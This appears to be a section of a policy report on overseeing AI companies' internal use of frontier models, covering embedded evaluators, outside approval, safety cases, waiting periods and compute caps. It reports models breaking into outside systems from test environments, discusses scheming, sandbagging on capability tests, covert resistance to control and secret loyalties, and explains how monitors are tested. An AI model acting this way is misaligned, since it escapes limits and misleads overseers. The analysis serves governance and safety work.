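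Monitoring has probably improved since the survey. Anthropic's policy now includes a goal, called "eyes on everything", of logging all critical AI-development activities and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Outsiders have also begun to see internal models earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

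### What Apollo's primer asks companies to adopt

In their 2025 primer, Stix and colleagues propose that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, with tests for scheming and controls to limit the damage if a model did scheme. They also propose an internal usage policy setting out which employees and AI systems may use each model, for what purposes and with what permissions. A technical team would apply the policy day to day, and an oversight board would supervise the team. The company would share important information with selected outsiders, including the government, and plan with the government for emergencies.

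The usage policy would fill the largest gap in the current frameworks. A safety case or risk report can establish that a model is safe enough to use, but staff also need to know whether they may give 5,000 copies of it access to the training cluster. With a written list of permitted uses, most work could start immediately, and the approver would deal only with exceptions. Anthropic has accepted part of this idea. It recommends that all companies whose models can automate research adopt an internal usage policy, with controls to ensure that even the chief executive cannot easily get around it. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

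### Embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. These embedded evaluators have access closer to an employee's than to a customer's. Apollo argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can look at training and internal use as they happen.

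Anthropic was the first company to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment and office space, and can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

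OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks across the company's models and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control in training, tests and internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and must confirm what staff say |
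| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

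Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and are allowed to explain publicly how the company's restrictions limited their work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

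Transluce's terms matter most for internal deployment. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may not publish its results on internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the models that never undergo release tests. But the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which gives the board some evidence that has not come through management. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

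That is less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that the evaluators' scope is "very narrow" and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage people who have something to report. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

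Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish during 2026. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though Anthropic made no redactions. By November, METR could state whether Anthropic had redacted anything that mattered to its conclusions.

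Under these arrangements, evaluators can inspect, publish and complain, and Transluce can take a dispute to the board's committee, but the company still decides whether to stop a use. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is useful to know that an evaluator with good access disagreed with the company about the threshold, but METR published its view on 5 November, nearly four months later, and the models had been in use in the meantime.

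SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but this does not address social ties.

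### The conflict of interest

Company approval lacks the neutral judge that a search warrant requires. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, top management normally makes the final decision, and is also responsible for revenue and keeping up with competitors. A safety officer may be more cautious, but works for the same company and may own shares in it. Company approval protects least against abuse by the company's own leaders, because the person who approves the use could be the one committing the abuse.

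A company can also change its own rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with narrower ones. It will now delay if, for example, it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise does not apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

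Anthropic replies that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument about how much one company can achieve, but it also gives any company a reason to approve its own request whenever a competitor is close behind. It therefore does little to address the concern about who decides.

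The companies can also point to checks on their leaders. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches anonymously and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. These measures could expose a bad decision if employees are willing to speak up. OpenAI's pause in August is better evidence that a company can restrain itself, since delaying its largest training run must have been expensive. But OpenAI paused after one of its models had already broken into outside systems.

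Anthropic says in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably governance by third parties, who would judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate, so it does not regard company approval as the final answer. It thinks national regulation might eventually provide this governance, with independent auditors and standards bodies doing so until then.

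## The case for approval by an outside body

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see a good deal but have no power to stop anything. Supporters of outside approval would give that power to someone the company does not employ, such as a government agency, a licensed auditor or a panel that works like a court. A company would need this outsider's approval before using a new model in its own research.

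### Who bears the risk

A company that starts a dangerous run gets nearly all of the benefit but bears only part of the possible harm. The organisations whose systems Claude entered from test environments in 2026 had nothing to gain from those tests and no say in them. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and one remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. This works badly for catastrophes because a company can lose no more than it owns. Damage worth ten times the company's value costs it no more than damage equal to its value, so beyond that point the threat of lawsuits gives it no further reason to be careful.

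Governments already require permission for other activities that endanger bystanders. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, considers how the United States could apply this approach to AI, using the regulators for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as models. Nuclear power is the closest comparison for internal deployment. A power company needs a licence to run a reactor on its own land, even though it does not sell the reactor, because an accident could reach the neighbours.

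### When the applicant is the chief executive

A company's safety officer may be able to refuse a research team, but has much less chance of refusing the chief executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives three reasons this could matter. A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part in a coup, with AI workers loyal to one person. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later models it helps to build. A few people could also have exclusive access to the best models for planning or hacking.

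All of this could happen through internal use, before a model goes on sale. The scenario is hypothetical, but at least one chief executive takes the general worry seriously. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). His reasons were that these companies control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

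If a chief executive wanted to run 5,000 copies of an unreleased, helpful-only model for a private project with the logs turned off, an internal approver who objected could lose their job. An outside approver could ask what the project is for, who will see the results and why the logs need to be off, and the chief executive could not fire them for asking. But an executive planning something illegal would not apply for approval, so the computing cluster would have to reject any large job without a code from the outside body, and the executive would have to be unable to switch this check off.

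Giving the decision to a government also creates a danger, because presidents and generals can abuse AI too, as the Forethought report recognises. An agency that can block a company's work can demand favours for letting it continue. Outside approval protects against a company's leaders only if the approver is reasonably independent of political leaders as well.

### Amodei's proposals

One of the most far-reaching proposals comes from Amodei, who heads a company that it would bind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, outlines five principles for American legislation. Amodei still regards a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants companies to slow down enough to get through the present period safely. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposals and responds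 to each on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

Under these proposals, a company would have to assess the model's alignment and the company's monitoring and security each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would also test the model, and embedded evaluators would check that the company's safeguards worked as it described. The government could block a commercial release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", but it would have to use "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Under a separate principle, companies would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

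In an American administrative process, an agency usually publishes its standards, lets the company respond, and explains its decision in writing. A court can then overturn the decision if the agency ignored the evidence or broke its own rules. A company whose internal deployment was blocked could argue, for example, that the agency had tested an old checkpoint or had let a competitor go ahead on the same evidence.

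The proposals leave two important matters open. First, if the government only had the power to block work, a company could start and continue until the government objected. An approval gate would also require the company to wait for an answer. The difference would matter little for a year-long project, but a run of a few days could finish before an official began to review it. Second, the risk assessment applies to a new model, but much of the danger comes from how the company uses it. A company that assessed a model for use by 50 researchers might not need a new assessment if it later started 10,000 copies on one task.

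Amodei would also keep other checks on companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. So if an approved deployment hurt someone, the victim could still sue.

### What Anthropic proposed in June

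The November essay goes further than the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. California's computing threshold is ten times higher, and its internal-use duties depend on revenue. The spending test matters for internal deployment because a company that kept its best models to itself might have little revenue but a large research budget.

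Each company would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model that is substantially riskier than those it sells. An independent evaluator would then publicly review the report. A government agency could act if the company had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could also act if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines or stop the company from deploying more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict the use of models already deployed.

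Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. One is to require it to go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders in emergencies. Another is to forbid it from acting on its own view of the risk. The second has a serious drawback. If a well-qualified evaluator with plenty of access mistakenly concluded that a model was safe, the agency could not act even if its own experts were sure the evaluator was wrong.

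The June framework mainly provides for review of internal use after the fact. A company could start a risky internal deployment in January and first describe it in a report in June. The framework allows the agency to prohibit "deployment" but does not specify whether that includes deployment within the company. Amodei's essay explicitly includes internal deployment and moves the assessment to the start of deployment.

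Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. This suspicion has some basis, since a large company can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a small one. But the thresholds would exempt small companies, and a rule on internal deployment would mostly burden the few companies that hold the strongest unreleased models, including Anthropic.

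### What Congress has considered

By September, Washington had moved closer to the June proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks among the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps.

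The reported blocking power covers only releases, and the draft would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the draft could leave internal deployment with less oversight than it has now, because the main American laws that mention internal deployment are state laws.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). That comes closer to addressing internal use, since the models in that case had not been released. A separate bill from Representative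 Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That power would be useful once something had gone wrong, but it would not require companies to get approval beforehand.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | On what grounds |
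|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | Releases, internal deployments and frontier training | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Deployment of further models and, in extreme cases, use of deployed ones | Missing or poor evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Release of certain models | The government judges them unsafe |
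| Lieu's bill, July 2026 | Operation of a model | Certain emergencies |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Nothing, going by its sponsors' summary | None |

Wider rules have supporters outside the industry. In a Brennan Center for Justice brief, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. By contrast, Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory review of any frontier model that a company wants to release in the United States, so a model kept inside the company would presumably not be reviewed.

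### Agency, auditor or panel

The table compares three of the forms an outside approver could take. The speeds it lists are guesses, since nobody has yet run such a system for internal AI use.

| | Government agency | Licensed auditor | Court-like panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Has to recruit it, but can use classified intelligence | Often has it already | Relies on technical staff and witnesses |
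| Independence | Good from companies, weaker from politicians | Poor if the company chooses and pays | Good if members have fixed terms |
| Speed | Days to months | Hours to weeks, if already inside the company | Hours, if a member is on call |
| Secrecy | Can protect secrets, but may also hide its own rules | Depends on contracts and the auditor's security | Private hearings, with little for the public to see |
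| Appeal | To a court | To the agency that licenses it | To a higher court |

An agency can demand documents and punish companies that lie. It may also know which foreign spies are after a company's weights, which no auditor could find out alone. Its weakness is its exposure to politics. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for whichever administration inherits it. The institute would rather companies kept voluntarily giving models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, before release. "Inevitably" is too strong, but the recent American record does not help the case for an agency.

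In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) reported in October that the administration still had not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. An AI company can reasonably keep its training methods secret, but a regulator has much less reason to hide the rules by which it judges companies. A company also cannot show that it has been treated unfairly if it doesn't know how its competitors were treated.

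Auditors have an advantage in expertise, but only a relative one. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A company could also pick the auditor that asks the fewest questions. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate auditors and assign the best ones to companies at random. A common industry fund could pay the auditors, and they could wait before taking a job at a company they had judged. These measures would remove much of the financial pressure on auditors, but would do less about friendships with the people they assess, which are likely in such a small field.

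A panel would most resemble the judge who issues a search warrant. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a similar board for a single national project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Congress would give the board, made up of technical experts, the power to approve or reject major decisions, particularly training new models and expanding what a system has permission to do. Expanding permissions would include giving agents access to a network or a training cluster.

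A panel could also hear both sides by appointing a technical expert to argue against each major application, with access to the same evidence as the company. But it has no laboratory, so someone else would need to run the tests. In one sensible arrangement, auditors would test the model, an agency would present the evidence, and the panel would decide, although three organisations would take longer than one and create more places from which secrets could be stolen.

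Appeals would tend to favour approval under any of these arrangements. A company knows when its application has been refused and can hire lawyers to appeal. The public would often not know about an approval, so nobody would appeal against it. A law could partly correct this by letting the embedded evaluators, or the expert who argued against the application, ask for a second review.

### How approval by safety case would work

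Whoever the approver is, the company would probably have to submit a safety case. Suppose it wants 2,000 copies of a new model to spend a month finding and fixing security holes in the company's software. The review might go as follows.

1. The company describes the use exactly, including the files, tools and networks that the agents can reach. It then makes its main claim, that the agents can do this work without causing serious harm.
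2. It lists the ways in which that claim could be wrong. The agents might plant a new security hole while repairing an old one, copy the model's weights to an outside server, or attack another organisation.
3. For each danger, it argues that the model is not capable of causing the harm, that the company's controls would stop it, or that the model would not try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable.
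4. It gives evidence. For example, staff might order a model to plant security holes on purpose, then count how many the monitor finds.
5. The reviewers try to break the argument. They repeat some of the tests, look for dangers missing from the list, and check whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test.
6. The approver refuses, approves or sets conditions. It might allow the project but require a person to sign off every change to the software that guards the weights.
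7. The approval ends after the month, or sooner if the model or its permissions change or new evidence undermines the case.

Even very good test results can leave a lot of doubt. If the monitor found all 300 planted holes, the reviewers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of holes like these. If it did miss 1% and a scheming model planted 100 holes, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one got through, assuming the attempts are independent. But the monitor would very probably have caught an earlier attempt by then, so the project's safety depends heavily on whether the company stops everything at the first alarm. The calculation also assumes that a real saboteur would use the same sorts of tricks as the test, which the reviewers cannot know.

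### Westover's objections

Many people in the industry now want to control the pace of AI by requiring companies to convince outside auditors that a model would not cause harm or escape human control. A company that failed to do so would stop development until it had dealt with the auditors' concerns. Westover (2026) thinks this is the wrong approach for now in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which the AI Futures Project published on the same day as Amodei's essay.

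One objection is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. The auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements about confusing and controversial evidence while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects the tests to produce no strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high, so dangerous deployments would still go ahead, but with official approval. That could be worse than having no approval process, if the approval reassured people who would otherwise have objected.

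Westover also argues that the approach would fail even with perfect auditors. If an auditor always knew whether a given deployment would directly cause harm, a company that followed the auditor's decisions could still develop a recipe for a dangerous model, decide not to deploy the model, and then have the recipe stolen by thieves who would not follow those decisions. Poor security could thus make it dangerous to continue research even when none of the company's deployments are dangerous.

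The box would also signal the company to stop only when it was already close to danger. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected. Competitors and foreign governments also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down today shows that it is serious. A sudden stop might also leave too little time to negotiate an international agreement.

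If bad behaviour could lead to a block, companies would also have a reason not to release models or run them on tests where they might misbehave, such as tests of hacking ability, so people would know less about what the best models could do. Westover adds two lesser concerns. Auditors might favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety, because there is no clear standard for a safety case. They might also block a model for too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

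### How far the objections reach

Amodei's version partly answers Westover's complaint that approval by safety case does not take security into account, because its risk assessments would. If the company could not protect its weights from a foreign state, the approver could refuse to let it train a model worth stealing. The power to block training would also let the government slow development earlier than a review of deployments would. It would not fully prevent theft, because a company can make valuable discoveries in small experiments that no one would call frontier training.

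The perverse incentive also seems fixable. An approver could refuse any company that skipped the hacking tests. It could also treat bad behaviour in a sealed test as useful evidence and penalise companies only for hiding the results. Companies would still have some reason to choose easy tests, which is why Amodei wants outsiders to do some of the testing.

The lack of a convincing safety case is harder to answer. In principle, if the company has the burden of proof and cannot meet it, the approver refuses. Westover argues that approvers under pressure would not refuse, and no rule about the burden of proof can guarantee that they will. Whether they did would depend largely on their independence and on whether a refusal stopped one risky project or the company's whole business.

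That is a reason to approve particular uses as well as models. A company may be unable to show that a powerful model is safe in general, yet have good evidence that 2,000 copies cannot reach the internet while they work on mathematics. The approver could allow the mathematics and refuse to let the same model manage the training cluster. Approving particular uses helps less if the model is good at escaping, and some insiders already describe unreleased models as very hard to contain. Even so, it gives the approver options besides accepting or rejecting the entire model.

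Lifland, who gave feedback on Westover's article, accepts much of the criticism but still wants the government to have the power to decide whether each internal deployment goes ahead. Contested decisions are hard to avoid because so little is known about measuring these risks, and Lifland sees "many huge problems" with letting officials make them. But without this power, the companies would decide, and Lifland considers government judgement better than trusting them to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public's interest.

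The two positions are compatible. Westover says risk assessment should inform the pace of AI, but objects to relying on it before the science of assessment is mature. Until then, Westover would prefer restrictions that do not require judging whether a particular model is safe, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

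## The case for fixed rules instead of case-by-case judgement

Fixed rules set a date, an amount or a score in advance and apply it to every company. To enforce the six-month limit that Westover suggests, an official would have to find out when a model finished training and whether anyone was using it for AI research, but would not have to decide whether the model was safe. Road law uses both fixed rules and case-by-case judgement. A driver who does 100 where the limit is 80 has broken the law even on an empty road, but a court trying someone for careless driving has to judge how they drove.

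Fixed rules are attractive mainly because they work without a mature science of AI risk, which approval by safety case seems to need. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, argues that the US government could impose simple limits on AI development almost immediately. A good system of risk assessment would take longer to prepare.

Fixed rules also leave less to argue about. A company can dispute for weeks whether a test result shows scheming, but not whether 60 days have passed. The AI Futures Project adds that a limit on computing power would apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government could not use it to punish one it disliked. A company might still bribe officials to overlook a breach, but this would be easier to catch than a risk assessor's bias, which nobody could prove. Companies would lobby over the numbers and exemptions while legislators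 were writing the rule, but they would mostly have that argument once, and in public.

### Waiting periods

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes the use of AI to improve AI as a spectrum. At one end, models do routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, as they have for years. At the other end, which Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this. He would draw a line between the two ends with the 60-to-90-day wait, which applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

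A fixed waiting period becomes stricter as progress speeds up, without anyone having to amend the rule. Suppose the wait is 60 days. If a company finishes a better model every six months, its researchers have to use the old one for two months out of every six. If it finishes one every 30 days, they are always two models behind, and if every ten days, six behind. Amodei calls the rule "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

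The main weakness of a waiting period is that research continues during it. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that companies can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none big enough to count as "significantly" more capable. In estimating how much time the rule would gain, Lifland generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement.

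Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, so staff could use a new model on the first day to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. The exemption is sensible, but the same experiment can improve both safety and capabilities. For example, a researcher who trains a model to spot errors in code also learns something about training a model to write better code.

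Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research is exempt, and it can end the experiment at any time. Even so, Lifland thinks the practice will be useful if longer waits follow. The company also delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. No rule required that delay. Anthropic chose its length and says it will extend it if necessary, which is the kind of case-by-case judgement that a fixed rule would replace.

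### Filing a hash before the wait begins

An auditor who enforces a waiting period needs to know when the company finished a model and whether the model now in use is the same one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes establishing both with a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one of a model's weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The company would send the auditor the hash of a checkpoint, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. Later, the auditor could check that the model in use matched the hash on file. The weights would never have to leave the company, so filing a hash would not expose them to theft.

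The wait would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90. Wang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests miss, such as faults that appear only when many copies work together or when a task takes a long time. The company could continue training a checkpoint during its wait. Wang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint too, but thinks this would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Companies would also keep discovering better algorithms while training was blocked, and could make a sudden jump when it resumed.

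Wang's coverage rule is meant to stop small improvements from adding up to a large one without a wait. A whole family of models has to wait as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Suppose that five points on some capability scale count as substantial, and that the last model to complete its wait scored 100. A checkpoint that scores 103 is exempt. If the next one scores 106, the family has to wait, because that checkpoint is six points better than the last model that waited. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, though Wang has not decided what it should be.

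There is also an emergency exception. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it, the auditor could release that checkpoint early, for use only against that incident. The company would still have to ask the auditor first, unlike police, who can act in an emergency without prior approval. A standards body or legislature would later confirm or revoke the permission.

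The hash's precision is also a drawback. If testers find a fault on the eighth day and the company retrains the model to fix it, the corrected model has new weights and a new hash, so strictly speaking its wait should start again. A company in a hurry might therefore leave a small fault unfixed. Wang mentions starting the wait from a checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the final one, but then someone has to judge similarity, which makes the rule less simple.

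A hash also gives the auditor no information about models the company has not filed. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a rule about internal deployment needs reliable accounts of how a company uses its computing power, because the company could otherwise do forbidden work on machines that nobody monitors.

### Older models, weaker models or public models only

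A waiting period in effect sets a short minimum age for models. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer minimum of nine months after training for any model that companies use to conduct or assist AI research. In December 2026, a company's researchers could use only models that finished training in March or earlier.

A fixed limit on using models for AI research inside the company would delay when a model there could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Companies would also probably release models to the public before their own researchers could use them for AI research, which would give outsiders time to react. The AI Futures Project expects the limit to have its largest effect if AI progress becomes very fast. People who doubt that progress will become that fast might accept the limit because they would expect it to change little.

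Another version limits capability instead of age. Companies could not use a model for AI research if it scored above a set level on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. This would keep a very capable model out of research however old it was. But a company might evade the limit by training its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on research tasks to see what it can really do, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of cheating. It also thinks a single country could hold the limit constant only if the limit was fairly high.

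Both versions need an auditor to decide which activities count as AI research. Ideally, testing, safety research and monitoring would be exempt, but the AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Dropping them could weaken monitoring, because a nine-month-old model may be poor at noticing what a new one is doing.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research and development, a rule that does not depend on a number. Brinton thinks the gap between internal and public models harms transparency and worsens the race between companies. Brinton concedes that the rule would not slow AI enough by itself, but it would be clear and would let companies keep earning money from their models.

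The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds a waiting period to this idea. A developer could not use a model to build a successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. The public version could have strong safeguards, and might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to catch up during the wait.

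Patel mainly argues that a company should take the smaller risk before the larger one. If it does not trust its monitors to catch a customer making a bioweapon, it should not trust them to notice a swarm of agents corrupting the next model's training data. Patel's rule would also bar a developer from building a successor with a model it considered too dangerous to release.

The two risks are somewhat less similar than this suggests. Many strangers would try to misuse a public model, so a model could be unfit for the public and still be safe enough for 50 trusted researchers on a closed network. Adam Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports the proposal but doubts that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence that a model is safe for AI research. Customers do not give a model access to its developer's training cluster, so a model that would misbehave there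 could still cause no trouble in public use. The rule could also tempt a company to release a model too early to start the 90 days.

Rules that apply only to public release leave a company's internal use of its models unrestricted. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from earlier in 2026, warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal deployment. Otherwise, the company's researchers could keep using its best model to build the next one while everyone else waited for access.

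### Caps on computing power

A compute cap limits how much of its computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how one could work. The company would log every job on its chips and how long it ran. AI tools and staff would separate the jobs that could make models more capable from those that could not, such as answering customers' questions. An outside auditor would check the totals, and the company would then publish them, perhaps every two weeks.

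A blog post by Larsen and Dean considers capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027, with the rest going to uses such as serving customers and safety research. In their illustration of a company without a cap, capabilities research takes 64% and serving customers takes 19%, so the cap would leave capabilities research with less than a quarter of its previous computing power. But the amount allowed under the cap would grow with the company's total. If the company doubled its chips every year, capabilities research would return to its old level in just over two years, so legislators might have to keep lowering the cap.

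The AI Futures Project's August version sets minimums instead. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. The 70% minimum would roughly reverse the way at least one company divides its computing power. In a passage that Yedidia quotes, Patel cites an estimate from a leaked investor letter that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude.

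To stop companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research, the AI Futures Project would make them publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that cheated would pay the full cost of a discovery and then have to share it with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best secret methods out of these experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The project would therefore start with perhaps 5% and let researchers apply to auditors for permission to withhold details.

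Companies could also get round a cap by having someone else do the work. For example, an outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell the data back, and its use of the model would look like any other customer's. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, but an auditor would then have to check that companies followed both rules.

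Even a cap that nobody evaded would miss discoveries that need little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing power used to develop each of 36 improvements in training methods behind the large models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the computing power needed doubled every year, so a cap may hinder future discoveries more than it would have hindered past ones. But Barnett doubts that caps alone would slow this kind of progress dramatically.

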